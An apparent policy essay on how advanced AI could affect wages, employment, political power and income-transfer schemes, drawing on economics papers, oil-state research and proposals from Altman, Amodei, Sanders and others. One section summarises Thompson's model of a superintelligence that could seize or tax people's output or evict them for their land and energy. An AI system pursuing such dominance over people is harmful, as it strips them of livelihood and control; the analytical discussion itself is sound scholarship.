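Real work probably won't get cheaper this quickly. Readers of Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that a business also pays for failed attempts and for people to check results, and that AI companies currently sell at a loss. If a person spends ten minutes of every hour checking an agent's emails, an hour of that work can't cost less than ten minutes' pay. Part of the job remains for as long as a person has to do the checking.

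A low wage would also buy more if AI made most goods cheap. An assistant on $2 an hour could eat well if a week's food cost $5. But AI can't make more land in the middle of a city, so her rent might not fall with her wage. Whether she could live on her pay would depend heavily on the price of housing and energy.

Compute can be scarce even while the cost of a given AI capability falls. Epoch AI expects a shortage to raise the price of the newest models, but it also expects smaller, cheaper models to soon match what the newest can do now. Scarcity would therefore mainly protect people whose work only the newest models can do, or no model can do yet. A translator whose work last year's model can do would get little protection, even if inventors were paying a lot for this year's model.

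### A hundred people and a thousand units

In a hypothetical economy, 100 people each produce 1 unit of output through their labour, and a stock of compute produces 1,000 units. AI can do every kind of work, so the outputs of labour and compute add up to 1,100 units.

Suppose one person in a group of 100 owns all the compute and rents it to the others, so that each of the 100 directs an agent using a hundredth of it. An agent produces 10 units, and its user's own labour produces 1. Because compute is scarce, users bid the rent up to 10 units, the most they would pay for an agent. Each of the other 99 keeps only the 1 unit from their own labour, and the owner gets 1,001. If everyone owned an equal share of the compute, each person would get 11.

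| Who directs the compute | Who owns it | Income |
|---|---|---|
| The owner | One person | 1,001 for the owner, 1 for everyone else |
| Everyone, through rented agents | One person | 1,001 for the owner, 1 for everyone else |
| A central operator | Everyone equally | 11 each |
| Everyone, through their own agents | Everyone equally | 11 each |

People's incomes here depend heavily on who owns the compute and not at all on who directs it. Zuckerberg's plan would put people in the second row, where nothing prevents the dole he warned about in 2025.

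The result depends on the rent. If rival owners kept building data centres, competition would push rents down towards the cost of building and running them. If the rent fell to 5 units, each of the 99 would keep 6. Competition can therefore spread some of the gains without shared ownership, but a single owner has no reason to let the rent fall.

### What skill in directing AI is worth

So far, nobody in the example directs AI better than anyone else. But a shopkeeper who knows her street and her customers might get more out of an agent than a stranger would. Suppose her knowledge raises what the compute yields by a fraction *g*. Other bidders lack this knowledge and still offer only 10 units for the agent, so she can rent it at that price and keep

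1 + 10*g*.

If *g* is 5 percent, she earns 1.5 units instead of 1. If it is 50 percent, she earns 6. She would have to double the yield to earn 11, which is what everyone gets under equal ownership without any special skill.

The economic case for individual direction depends on the size of *g*. If *g* is large, letting people direct their own agents makes society richer and gives them something to sell. If it is close to zero, people may still value the freedom to direct their agents, but they will earn little more by doing so.

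Even a small advantage could be worth a lot if compute became abundant. With 100 units' worth of compute per person instead of 10, a *g* of 10 percent would be enough to earn her 11 units. Her income would also keep growing with compute, which Restrepo's ceiling rules out. Restrepo would reply that directing AI is also work that enough compute can do. The disagreement is partly about whether people will always know something useful that an AI can't find out more cheaply.

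She could also lose the gain in other ways. If thousands of people were equally good at directing agents, they would bid up the rent, and the owner would get most of the benefit. A supplier that knew she couldn't easily switch could charge her more. Her agent might also learn what she knows, and if its maker could use that knowledge elsewhere, she would have trained her own competitor. And she can only sell knowledge that is useful to others, so knowing exactly what garden she wants will get her a better garden but no income.

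People still add a good deal to at least some skilled work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarises a November 2026 test of six models on real tasks from the group's own research. None of the models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even the two that lead its index of general ability. This suggests an expert in charge of an agent can improve the result considerably, but it doesn't show that most people could, since Epoch AI's staff are specialists doing work they know well.

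### What the employment data show

The most detailed evidence on young workers comes from the monthly records of ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used these records to follow individual workers and compare occupations that AI could affect heavily, such as software development and customer service, with less exposed ones.

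*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Smith, 2026) summarises an August 2026 update that found no widespread job loss. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in occupations highly exposed to AI was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed ones. The gap had been 15 percent a year earlier. It came mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals, and pay had changed little.

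Experienced workers showed no such gap. Employment fell among young people in occupations that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, and rose among experienced workers in occupations that rely on knowledge gained through practice. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising where they mostly use it to assist workers. We would expect this pattern if experience made people better at directing AI. But if firms stop hiring beginners, fewer people will get that experience.

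The researchers say they can't yet tell how much of the gap AI caused. The gap remained when they excluded technology firms and accounted for rising interest rates and remote work. However, it shrank when they accounted for education, and some of the trends began before generative AI was in wide use. The gap is also larger in ADP's data than in national surveys, and estimates that account for changes in each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to the method.

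Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found much less cause for alarm. They used June to August 2026 data from the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey. Unemployment among recent graduates didn't jump compared with earlier summers, or rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but weren't officially unemployed added nearly two percentage points to the graduates' rate, but this broader rate still showed no significant increase in 2026.

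Both studies could be right. If graduates who can't find programming jobs work in cafés instead, employment in an exposed occupation falls but unemployment doesn't rise. The household survey also covers far fewer people than ADP's records, so it could miss a moderate effect. The studies disagree most about how serious the problem is, and several years of data on graduates' earnings would help settle that more than another summer's unemployment rate.

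Workers' own reports suggest that few have lost jobs to AI. In a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers in the summer of 2026, about 3 percent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). About 6 percent had found a job that didn't exist before AI, and 9 percent attributed a promotion to AI. But workers may not know why they lost a job, and applicants can't report openings that firms never advertised.

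None of this shows which long-run model is right. In Korinek and Suh's example, wages rise until machines can do more than four-fifths of tasks, so wages could rise for years even in an economy where they will later collapse.

### Whether small firms could replace the lost jobs

Zuckerberg expects companies to become smaller and more numerous, with a few people and their agents running large businesses. Amodei agrees this is possible. He has predicted that one person will be able to build a billion-dollar company, and says teams of a few people already run businesses with hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. But he doesn't name any of these businesses, and Zuckerberg gives no figures for his forecast.

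A few very successful firms wouldn't employ many people. If the average firm shrank from 50 people to 5, the economy would need ten times as many firms to keep the same number of jobs. Customers would also have to buy what all those firms produced. An AI agent that helps one person start a design studio would also help her competitors, and they might compete away most of the profit.

Counts of new businesses are weak evidence about whether people could still earn a living. According to the US Census Bureau, applications to start a business rose from about 3.5 million in 2019 to about 5.4 million in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and most applicants never hire anyone. Better evidence would be how many new firms survive for several years, what their owners earn after paying for AI, and whether those owners left good jobs to start them. A laid-off accountant who earns half her old salary from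 a one-person firm would add to the count of new businesses even though she is worse off.

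## Whether living on transfers takes away people's power

If wages collapsed, people who owned no AI would live on whatever a government or company paid them. The payments might be generous, since a fully automated economy could be very rich. But people with nothing to offer in return might have no way to prevent cuts.

### The intelligence curse

The resource curse is the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have worse governments and poorer citizens than their wealth would suggest. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) expect AI to create similar incentives in any country that relies on it. Their argument has five steps.

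1. States and companies invest in people because people bring in taxes and profits, and because people can threaten their hold on power by voting or rebelling.
2. AI and robots come to do nearly all work more cheaply than people.
3. States then get most of their revenue from AI companies, and companies get their profits from AI systems, so schools, training and wages no longer bring either of them a return.
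4. Both stop investing in people. A state that taxed AI to pay its citizens could fall behind rivals that didn't.
5. People without earnings have little to bargain with, so at best they live on charity.

In Emerson's terms, people would depend on the state more than ever, while the state would hardly depend on them. Drago and Laine accept that parents would still want human teachers. But parents without earnings couldn't pay teachers, and the state would gain nothing by educating workers it didn't need.

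They also suggest tracking the share of government revenue that comes from corporate taxes to tell whether the curse is developing. In 2022, that share averaged 11.5 percent across the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Oil provides about 30 percent of Norway's state revenue and 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's. If taxes on AI companies pushed the corporate share towards those levels, governments would have less reason to care what their citizens earned.

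The argument's weak point is that AI income removes rulers' financial reason to invest in people but not their political one. Most pensioners do no paid work, yet they receive some of the largest transfers in rich democracies, and politicians are afraid to cut them. However, workers support pensioners because they have elderly parents and expect to retire themselves. Pensioners' success therefore doesn't show how much votes would achieve in a country where hardly anyone worked.

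### Why votes might not be enough

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues explain how votes could lose their force. They say people keep institutions working in their interests partly through deliberate acts, such as voting or boycotting a company, and partly because institutions can't run without people's work. They think the need for people's work may matter more, although it is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

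A government needs its citizens' taxes, but it also needs soldiers and officials, who can refuse its orders, and judges, who use discretion when they apply the law. AI could replace all three groups, which could also make coups easier. Even if elections continued, politicians might rely on AI systems to draft, interpret and carry out laws. Voters could then replace the politicians without changing much of what the government did.

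People could lose power without anyone planning it. A company that keeps people in charge of decisions may lose customers to one that lets faster AI decide, and states face similar pressure from rival states. Losses of economic and political power also reinforce each other, because companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the profit lobbying against laws that would protect workers.

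Kulveit and colleagues describe a mild and a severe outcome. In the mild one, people are richer than today but have a shrinking share of influence over the economy. In the severe one, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet basic needs. Transfers would help against both. Consumers account for about 70 percent of spending in the US economy, and a person who receives a monthly payment still helps decide which shops survive by choosing where to spend it. But this influence would last only as long as the payments did, and it would shrink if AI businesses mostly bought from one another.

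In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho reaches a similar conclusion. He writes that European elites gave up wealth and power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries partly to prevent riots and strikes, which would have stopped production. Robots don't strike, and AI surveillance makes riots easier to prevent. He cites evidence that local governments in China buy facial-recognition systems after unrest, and that these purchases quell it.

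Carvalho also imagines a rich family that owns a car factory. Today the family sells cars, pays its workers and spends the profits, and the state can tax every step. With advanced AI, the family could switch the factory to building robots that grow its food, make its clothes and clean its house. It would need no staff or customers, so the state would have no sales or wages to tax. Carvalho concludes that elites would then have no incentive to support a basic income.

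Carvalho considers this outcome unlikely but catastrophic, and he assumes that elites would mostly act together. Rival politicians have often extended rights to win supporters against each other, and they might keep doing so as long as elections decided who governed. The family would also need land and energy, which are hard to hide from a tax collector. But a state strong enough to tax such families would need AI police of its own, and ordinary people might have little power over it.

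### Whether people would resist in time

The philosopher Petr Jedlička thinks these accounts leave out how people would react. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he objects that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes feedback loops that make things worse but none that slow the process down. In reality, people who see a threat organise. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. The people AI displaces may be better at organising than those workers were, because many of them are highly skilled. American screenwriters, for example, demanded rules on the use of AI when they went on strike in 2023.

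Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. The European Union has strong labour protections and may cushion job losses better than the United States. This counts against Kulveit and colleagues' expectation that disempowerment would be global, although they could reply that competition would eventually put the more protective countries at a disadvantage.

He is right that people would resist. But he concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, even though their employers still needed workers. A strike puts pressure on an employer only if the employer can't easily replace the strikers. So resistance would work best before AI could do most jobs, when many people might not yet feel threatened. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI, similarly argues that governments should pass the tax while they still have a reason to.

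People might also get little warning that they are losing power. In *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, Krugman (2026) thinks AI probably won't cause mass unemployment, but expects it to speed up the fall in labour's share of income, which he says could lead to social unrest and challenges to democracy. People might lose leverage over many years without the sudden layoffs that would lead them to protest.

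In *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Roger Myerson (2026) divides workers into "networkers", who could work from home during the pandemic, and "caretakers", who had to be there in person. Motors and electricity helped create millions of jobs for networkers in the twentieth century, and the resulting growth of the educated middle class may have helped democracy spread. Myerson expects job losses to fall on networkers, whom AI can most easily replace, so far fewer people could end up directing large organisations. His link between the middle class and democracy is tentative, but it suggests that people could lose political influence while there were still plenty of jobs caring for children and repairing roofs.

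### What oil did to democracy

Oil-rich countries provide the best available test of what happens when a state can get rich without its people's work. Political scientists call a state that gets most of its income this way a rentier state.

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, used data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. He scored each country's democracy from 0 to 10 and estimated how the score depended on oil exports five years earlier, allowing for average income, religion, membership of the OECD and the country's earlier score. Leaving out some of these factors, his result was roughly

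*R*<sub>*t*</sub> = 0.25*R*<sub>*t*−5</sub> − 0.035*O*<sub>*t*−5</sub> + other factors,

where *R* is the democracy score and *O* is fuel exports as a percentage of national output. A country as reliant on oil as Kuwait or Nigeria, where fuel exports were about 45 percent of output, would score around 1.5 points lower because of its oil.

The harm was greater in poor countries. Suppose a country of 20 million people finds oil worth $10 billion a year. Ross's estimates imply a loss of 0.93 points if its average income is $800 a year, but 0.16 points if it is $8,000. Mineral exports did similar damage, while exports of food and other crops did none. The difference supports Drago and Laine, because farming needs far more workers than drilling does.

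Ross also tested whether taxation explained the pattern. Countries that raised more of their revenue from taxes on income, profits and sales were more democratic, and allowing for this reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17 percent. However, his measure combined taxes on people with taxes on companies. A state funded by taxing AI companies' profits would score high on it even if its citizens paid nothing. So we can't infer from this result whether taxes on AI companies would support democracy like an income tax or weaken it like oil.

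A more basic problem is that Kuwait and Sweden differ in many ways besides oil. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, therefore compared each country with itself over time, using data going back to 1800. They found no evidence that oil or minerals made countries less democratic. Ross had already reported in a footnote that the effect of oil lost statistical significance when he made this kind of comparison.

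Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, then reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and found that both sides were partly right. No country produced much oil before 1918. Until the 1970s, a few international companies kept most of the profit from oil produced outside the West. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced better terms on the companies, and rulers began to receive the money. From about 1980, oil strongly reduced the chance that a dictatorship would become a democracy, even when Andersen and Ross compared each country with itself at different times. After 1980, countries with little or no oil became democracies at more than twice the rate of countries producing at least $100 worth per person a year, and at five times the rate of those producing at least $500 worth.

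They also found a mistake in another of Haber and Menaldo's arguments. Haber and Menaldo had pointed out that most of 53 resource-rich countries became more democratic over time. But countries without oil moved further towards democracy over the same years, so the oil states were falling behind.

Oil began to protect dictators when the state took the income from private companies, and a large tax on AI would also move income from companies to the state. A government that taxed AI companies to share the proceeds with its citizens could therefore come to need those citizens less. Leaving the money with the companies might not be any safer, because the largest AI companies are based in the countries whose politics they would influence, whereas the oil companies were mostly foreign.

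The evidence is stronger on whether oil helps dictators survive than on whether it destroys democracies, so the oil research fits China's government better than America's. Ross's later review, *Politics of the resource curse*, still refers to "many unresolved puzzles". Oil also leaves a state dependent on engineers, soldiers and foreign buyers, while AI might eventually replace the engineers and soldiers.

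### Oman, Equatorial Guinea and Norway

Rentier states differ widely in how they treat their people. *Position* states that most citizens of Saudi Arabia, Venezuela and Oman live in abject poverty, but this is badly wrong about Oman. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. Oman's child mortality fell from 159 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Equatorial Guinea's infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and most of its people stayed very poor.

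Eibl and Hertog argue that some rulers, including Oman's, faced a credible threat of revolt and provided public services to prevent it. On this account, even an autocrat with plenty of oil money will share it if his people can threaten him. Drago and Laine reply that such a ruler could return to repression later, and that AI would help him detect a revolt before it became a threat. Oman's case also shows that being well looked after is different from having power, since Omanis got excellent health care from a sultan they couldn't vote out.

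Norway's oil fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 for each person, and the country is one of the world's most successful democracies. Drago and Laine quote the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, who notes that when companies found the oil, Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905. It also had honest officials, reliable courts and a critical press. Drago and Laine cite another study, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already quite democratic did not.

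*The Intelligence Curse* compares Norway with the Congo, its example of failure. A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that the two countries differ in too many ways for the comparison to prove anything. The authors replied by quoting the political scientist Terry Lynn Karl, who expected countries that rely on the same export to develop similar states unless they had built strong states first. The criticism of this pair is fair, but the wider pattern doesn't depend on the Congo, and it fits Ross's finding that oil did less harm in richer countries.

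Norway therefore gives some reason to think that a democracy could receive a large AI income without becoming a dictatorship, but it doesn't show that a democracy could survive on AI income alone. About 70 percent of the Norwegian state's revenue comes from sources other than oil, and Norwegians still work and staff the army, the courts and the tax office. If they all refused to cooperate, the government would be helpless. No country has yet tested whether good institutions last once the government no longer needs its citizens' cooperation.

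### Whether taxpayers demand more

According to part of the rentier-state theory, citizens who pay no tax may see the budget as somebody else's money and watch less closely how the government spends it. Historians have traced parliaments in England and France to kings' need to raise taxes. However, Ross quotes the political scientist John Waterbury, who found that heavy taxes in the Middle East had provoked revolts but not pressure for democracy.

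Two field experiments tested this directly. In one of them, *Keeping the Public Purse* (2013), Laura Paler ran an information campaign in a district on Java, Indonesia, that led some residents to think of the local budget as coming from their taxes and others to think of it as a windfall. Those who thought about taxes were more willing to monitor the budget and act against the politicians in charge.

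Jonathan Weigel's *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (2020) studied a property tax campaign in the Congolese city of Kananga, where almost nobody had been paying the tax. The provincial government sent collectors to a random selection of the city's 356 neighbourhoods. In those neighbourhoods, 11.6 percent of owners paid, compared with 0.1 percent elsewhere. Residents of the taxed neighbourhoods were also about five percentage points more likely to attend a public meeting with officials or submit an evaluation of the government, an increase of 31 percent. Since few people paid, being asked to pay may have mattered as much as paying.

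These experiments suggest that taxation makes people more active citizens, at least in places where the state had asked little of them before. They measured what citizens did, but not whether the government gave way. A state that wanted active citizens could pay everyone $2,000 a month and collect $200 of it back as a visible tax. People might then watch the budget more closely, but they would gain no bargaining power. The state would only be getting its own money back, so it would lose nothing if they refused to pay.

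### A ruler's interest in productive subjects

The economist Mancur Olson gave a reason for optimism about powerful rulers. A bandit passing through a village takes everything, but one who controls it for years does better to take a moderate share, because people who keep most of what they produce will produce more. Olson called the second bandit's stake in the village's output an "encompassing interest".

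Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, applies the idea to a superintelligence that cares nothing for people and is too strong for them to punish. It can take everything at once, which yields *S* this year and a much smaller amount, *s*, in every later year. Or it can impose a tax that yields *T* every year. Let *δ* be the value it puts on income a year from now, as a fraction of the same income today. It will choose to tax if

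*δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

Suppose the superintelligence can get 100 now and 10 a year afterwards by taking everything, or 40 a year by taxing people. It will tax them rather than take everything if it values income next year at least two-thirds as much as the same income this year. Thompson expects it to be patient because it has no natural lifespan. The same arithmetic applies to a dictator or a company.

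However, the argument holds only while people produce something the ruler wants. In a footnote, Thompson relies on comparative advantage to explain why a superintelligence would want people's output. Comparative advantage would protect people only while the compute needed to replace them cost more than what they consumed.

The model also leaves out what the ruler could do with the resources people use. Suppose their land, water and energy would be worth 25 a year to the ruler if AI used them instead. While people yield 40 a year in tax, the ruler gains by letting them stay. If AI can make the same goods so cheaply that people's output yields only 5 in tax, the ruler gains by evicting them. A patient ruler would have even more reason to do so than an impatient one, because the loss from keeping people on would recur every year.

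Thompson's other protections have the same limit. People could flee from one superintelligence to a rival, but only if the rival wanted them. They could refuse to produce anything until a superintelligence paid them in advance, but this works only if it needs what they make. He suggests that they could pay an AI to pollute less even if it wanted nothing they owned, though it is hard to see what they would pay it with.

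A human ruler might still want admiration or votes from people who produced nothing. The desire for admiration would give those people little protection, since a ruler could get admiration from a small court or from AI companions. The need for votes would protect them much better if the law still required the ruler to win elections.

Even where Olson's argument holds, people can still lack freedom. Thompson notes that a patient slave-owner would feed and educate his slaves and treat their illnesses if that made them more productive.

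### Dependence on a state and on a boss

In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit defends the republican view that people are unfree when others have unchecked power over them, even if they never use it. He calls freedom from such power non-domination. A slave with a kind owner lacks it, and someone who has to flatter the person who pays her is in a similar position, whether that person is an official or a shopkeeper.

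By this standard, many jobs are worse than many transfers. A shop assistant in a town with one employer may have to put up with insults and unpaid overtime, because the owner can dismiss her and nobody else will hire her. A pensioner whose payment is fixed by law doesn't have to please anyone to receive it. People accept a lot of humiliation to earn a wage, although Zuckerberg's word "dole" associates humiliation with transfers.

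The philosopher Philippe Van Parijs made the best-known case for transfers as a source of freedom. In *Real Freedom for All* (1995), he argued that people are really free only if they have the means, as well as the legal right, to do what they might want to do. He therefore wanted every adult to receive the highest income the economy could sustain, with no means test or work requirement. Recipients could then refuse bad jobs and afford to take badly paid ones they enjoyed.

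Critics reply that people who could work shouldn't live off those who do. This objection is serious today, when taxes on workers would pay for much of a basic income. It would be much weaker in an economy where AI did the work and there were no jobs for the recipients to take.

Conditions on a benefit change who holds power over the recipient. Suppose the assistant earns $2,000 a month and would get a benefit of $1,200 if she lost her job through no fault of her own. If she quits because her boss insults her, an official may decide that she left without good reason and pay her nothing. The benefit protects her much less against her boss, and it makes her depend on the official too. If the $1,200 came without conditions, she could quit and still pay her rent.

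AI would make conditions on payments much cheaper to enforce. At present, an official can check only a few things about each claimant. An AI system could monitor everyone's job applications, spending and political messages, so a government or company could attach far more conditions to each payment. This would be a good reason to prefer unconditional payments even if today's conditions seem mild.

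Unconditional payments would still leave people dependent on whoever set the amount. But a government that paid everyone the same could not easily punish one critic by cutting only her payment, and cutting everyone's would give them all a reason to oppose it. Pettit would not call the government's power domination if citizens controlled it on equal terms, through elections they could win and courts that would hear them. So transfers would be compatible with freedom if recipients kept real control over whoever paid them. *Gradual Disempowerment* warns that they might keep only the appearance of control.

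Van Parijs's argument also weakens as work disappears. A basic income gives the assistant power over her boss because the boss needs somebody to do the job. If an AI agent would do it, she loses that power even though she can still refuse.

### Whether wider control would help

Zuckerberg's memo linked the dole to central control of AI. Some reasons to fear dependence apply only under central control, but others would apply just as much if everyone directed their own AI.

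| Reason for losing power | If a few parties control AI | If many people direct their own AI |
|---|---|---|
| Employers and the state no longer need people's work | Applies | Applies once AI can do the work without its user |
| The state relies on a few large taxpayers | Applies | Applies only if a few people own the AI |
| One party can cut off both people's AI and their income | Applies | Doesn't apply if people own the hardware or can switch supplier |
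| The state can police people without human officers | Applies | Applies, but people have AI to help them organise and watch officials |
| Competition punishes companies or states that spend on people | Doesn't apply to a single world authority | Applies |

Distributed control of AI would help most against a payer who threatened to withhold payments. A government couldn't easily silence someone who could live on the income from her own AI agent and hardware. Distributed control would help least with the loss of work, which can happen without central control. Carvalho similarly expects that if AI became cheap enough for anyone to run, AI companies would have much less power over governments, but he thinks elites would still stop needing workers.

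Central control has one advantage here, because a single world authority could pay people generously without fear that a more ruthless rival would overtake it. Competing states could do the same only if they reached an agreement and each could check that the others were keeping to it.

Drago and Laine therefore want to keep people able to create economic value, as well as to prevent any government, company or small group from monopolising AI. Their proposals, summarised in *The Intelligence Curse*, include building AI that makes people more productive instead of replacing them, and making institutions more democratic before the pressure becomes too strong.

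They find some encouragement in ancient history. Bronze was scarce, so bronze weapons gave power to a small elite who fought from chariots. Iron was common enough to arm armies of ordinary men, and power spread more widely. But an iron sword was useless without someone to hold it, so a ruler who wanted more swords in battle had to win over more men, whereas a ruler who wants more AI agents can build another data centre. Giving people agents would therefore increase their power much more if the agents worked better with them than without them, or if people also owned the machines that run them.

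## Ways to pay people, and who can withdraw them

People could live on what AI produces by owning the machines. A government could also tax AI companies and pay people cash, top up the wages of people who had to take worse jobs, or give everyone some compute. Under each scheme, somebody can still reduce or stop the income, and most of the schemes give recipients little influence over AI.

| Scheme | What funds it | What each person legally holds | Who can cut it | Say over AI |
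|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic income | Taxes on income, companies or land | A right to payments while the law stands | The legislature | None |
| Wage insurance | General taxation | A temporary claim after taking a worse-paid job | The legislature, and officials who judge claims | None |
| Capital account | Government deposits, perhaps with AI shares | Investments in her own name | A legislature that taxes accounts, or a falling market | Little, since fund managers usually vote the shares |
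| Public wealth fund | A tax in shares, or company donations | A right to whatever dividend the law provides | The legislature, the fund's managers or a falling market | Depends on the size of the stake and who votes it |
| Compute allotment | Owners of data centres, by law or by choice | A credit with an operator, or title to part of a machine | The operator or a government | She directs her own agent but not what labs build |
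| Open global investment | Investors' own money | Ordinary shares | The host government or controlling shareholders | Votes, unless the founders keep control |

### What $12,000 a year would cost

The United States has about 340 million people. Paying each of them $12,000 a year would cost $4.08 trillion, or about 13 percent of the country's annual output of roughly $32 trillion.

That figure overstates the burden, because many people would be funding at least part of their own payment. If the average income were $80,000 a person, a flat income tax of 15 percent would fund a payment of $12,000 each. Someone earning $40,000 would pay $6,000 in tax and be $6,000 better off, while someone earning $160,000 would be $12,000 worse off. But if wages collapsed, the owners of capital would have to pay nearly all of the tax.

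A fund would need far more money at the start. If it earns a fraction *r* a year after inflation and pays out all of that, it must hold

$4.08 trillion / *r*.

A fund that paid out 4 percent a year would need $102 trillion, or $300,000 for each person, to pay everyone $12,000 a year. That is more than half of the roughly $180 trillion that American households own.

Five AI companies, each with Anthropic's revenue of $65 billion a year, could cover only 8 percent of the $4.08 trillion, even if they had no costs and handed over every dollar. For now, a government that wanted to pay everyone $12,000 would have to tax the rest of the economy. Rapid growth could make the payment easier to fund. If output grew 18 percent a year, as in one of Korinek and Suh's simulations, it would double in just over four years, and the same payment would then take about 6 percent of it.

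### Altman's tax on companies and land

*Moore's Law for Everything* (Altman, 2021) proposes an American Equity Fund. Each year, companies above a certain size would give the fund shares worth 2.5 percent of their market value, and landowners would pay it 2.5 percent of their land's value, in dollars. The fund would distribute the shares and dollars to every citizen over 18.

Altman valued American companies at $50 trillion and private land at $30 trillion, and assumed both values would double in ten years. He also assumed that a 2.5 percent tax on them would lower the doubled total by 15 percent, to $136 trillion. The tax would then raise $3.4 trillion, or about $13,500 for each of 250 million adults. More than 60 percent of that would be paid in shares, so a tenant who needed rent money would have to sell some, perhaps to people who already owned many.

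If nobody sold, citizens would own about 22 percent of these companies after ten years. Altman proposed banning people from selling or borrowing against future distributions, so they couldn't lose their lifetime income through one bad decision. He also wanted a constitutional amendment to set the range of the tax, mainly to stop people voting themselves more money. A minimum rate in the same amendment would make the tax hard to cut.

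In GovAI's *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI* (2022), the economist William Gale liked the idea of making everybody an owner, but warned that if the government taxed only companies and land, people would move their money into bank accounts, gold, art and yachts. Altman answered that a company is easier to tax than a rich person because it has a share price. That is true of listed companies, but private ones are harder to value. In his essay, Altman suggests letting large private companies defer the tax for a limited number of years.

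OpenAI's current proposals are vaguer than Altman's 2021 plan, which named a rate that every large company would have to pay. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) suggested a nationally managed public wealth fund, with AI companies contributing part of the initial money (The Next Web, 2026), but left the companies to work out with policymakers how to fund it. The paper also recommended higher capital gains taxes for top earners and taxes on companies' AI earnings (The Decoder). It describes these ideas as "early and exploratory", and in August OpenAI gave grants to 14 independent projects that would test or challenge them (OpenAI, *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age*, 2026).

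### Wage insurance and capital accounts

Amodei's June 2026 proposals begin with people who can still find work. If someone has to take a lower-paid job, wage insurance pays her the difference between her old and new salaries. In the version Anthropic (2026) published alongside his essay, the government makes these payments for a limited time and up to a cap. If a programmer's salary falls from $90,000 to $60,000 and the cap is $10,000 a year, she recovers a third of her loss.

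Anthropic cites American evidence that wage insurance gets more people into work and pays for itself through extra income tax and lower spending on unemployment benefits. It adds that studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging. The larger problem is that wage insurance pays nothing to someone who can't find a job, so it would help least if AI did most of the work.

Anthropic would add income support as unemployment rose. At about 10 percent, unemployment benefits would automatically last longer in every state. In past crises, Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions. An automatic rule gives recipients some protection because opponents would have to pass a law to stop the payments, rather than just do nothing. People who ran out of benefits could get monthly payments for basic needs, and those who took jobs in short-staffed fields such as child care would get more.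 New workers would have to document a job search before qualifying, which would give officials some power over them.

Amodei thinks that if unemployment passed its historical peaks, a basic income might be necessary, with taxes on relevant companies or capital gains to pay for it. Anthropic lists several other possibilities, including a tax on each unit of AI use, but says it isn't ready to advocate any of them.

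Capital accounts are meant to start much earlier. The federal government already puts $1,000 into an investment account for each American child born from 2025 through 2028. Amodei says these accounts can hold only index funds. Anthropic wants to extend them to adults, starting with young workers and people in occupations exposed to AI, and to let the accounts hold shares in AI companies. *Innovation Accounts should do for the potential AI job wipeout* (Cannon, 2026) proposes similar adult accounts that would hold technology stocks.

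An account in a person's own name is harder to take back than a benefit, but it would take a very long time to replace a wage. If a child's $1,000 grows by 5 percent a year after inflation, it reaches about $2,400 by her eighteenth birthday, and withdrawing 4 percent a year would give her $96. At the same rates, the government would have to deposit about $184,000 today to give a worker $12,000 a year starting ten years from now. Anthropic concedes that the accounts grow slowly and can't make up for permanent job losses on their own if those losses come soon.

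### A public fund that owns AI shares

In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would make AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales hand over half their stock to a sovereign wealth fund in a one-time tax. His Senate office estimated in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that paying out 5 percent of the fund each year would give every American just over $1,000. The fund would have to be nearly 12 times as large to pay each person $12,000 at that rate.

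A commission of seven would vote the shares and could block company decisions it thought harmful. Americans would not hold the shares themselves. With half the votes at every large AI company, the commission would have more influence over AI than the public would have under any other scheme here. But the president would nominate its members from a list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them, so a party that controlled the presidency and Congress could fill it with allies. Roll Call (2026) judged the bill unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress.

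OpenAI has discussed giving the government 5 percent of its stock and having other leading labs do the same. TechSpot put OpenAI's value at $852 billion, so 5 percent would be worth $42.6 billion. At a 4 percent return, that would pay each American $5 a year. If all the companies covered by Sanders's bill gave 5 percent, the payment would be about $82, based on his office's valuation. Fortune (2026) reported that the administration would probably need approval from Congress to hold the shares.

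A stake that small would rarely decide a shareholder vote, but it could affect regulation. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) pointed out that the government would have a financial interest in deciding whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. The government had delayed GPT-5.6 only days before news of the talks broke. If the dividend became large enough for voters to notice, they too would have a reason to want risky models on sale.

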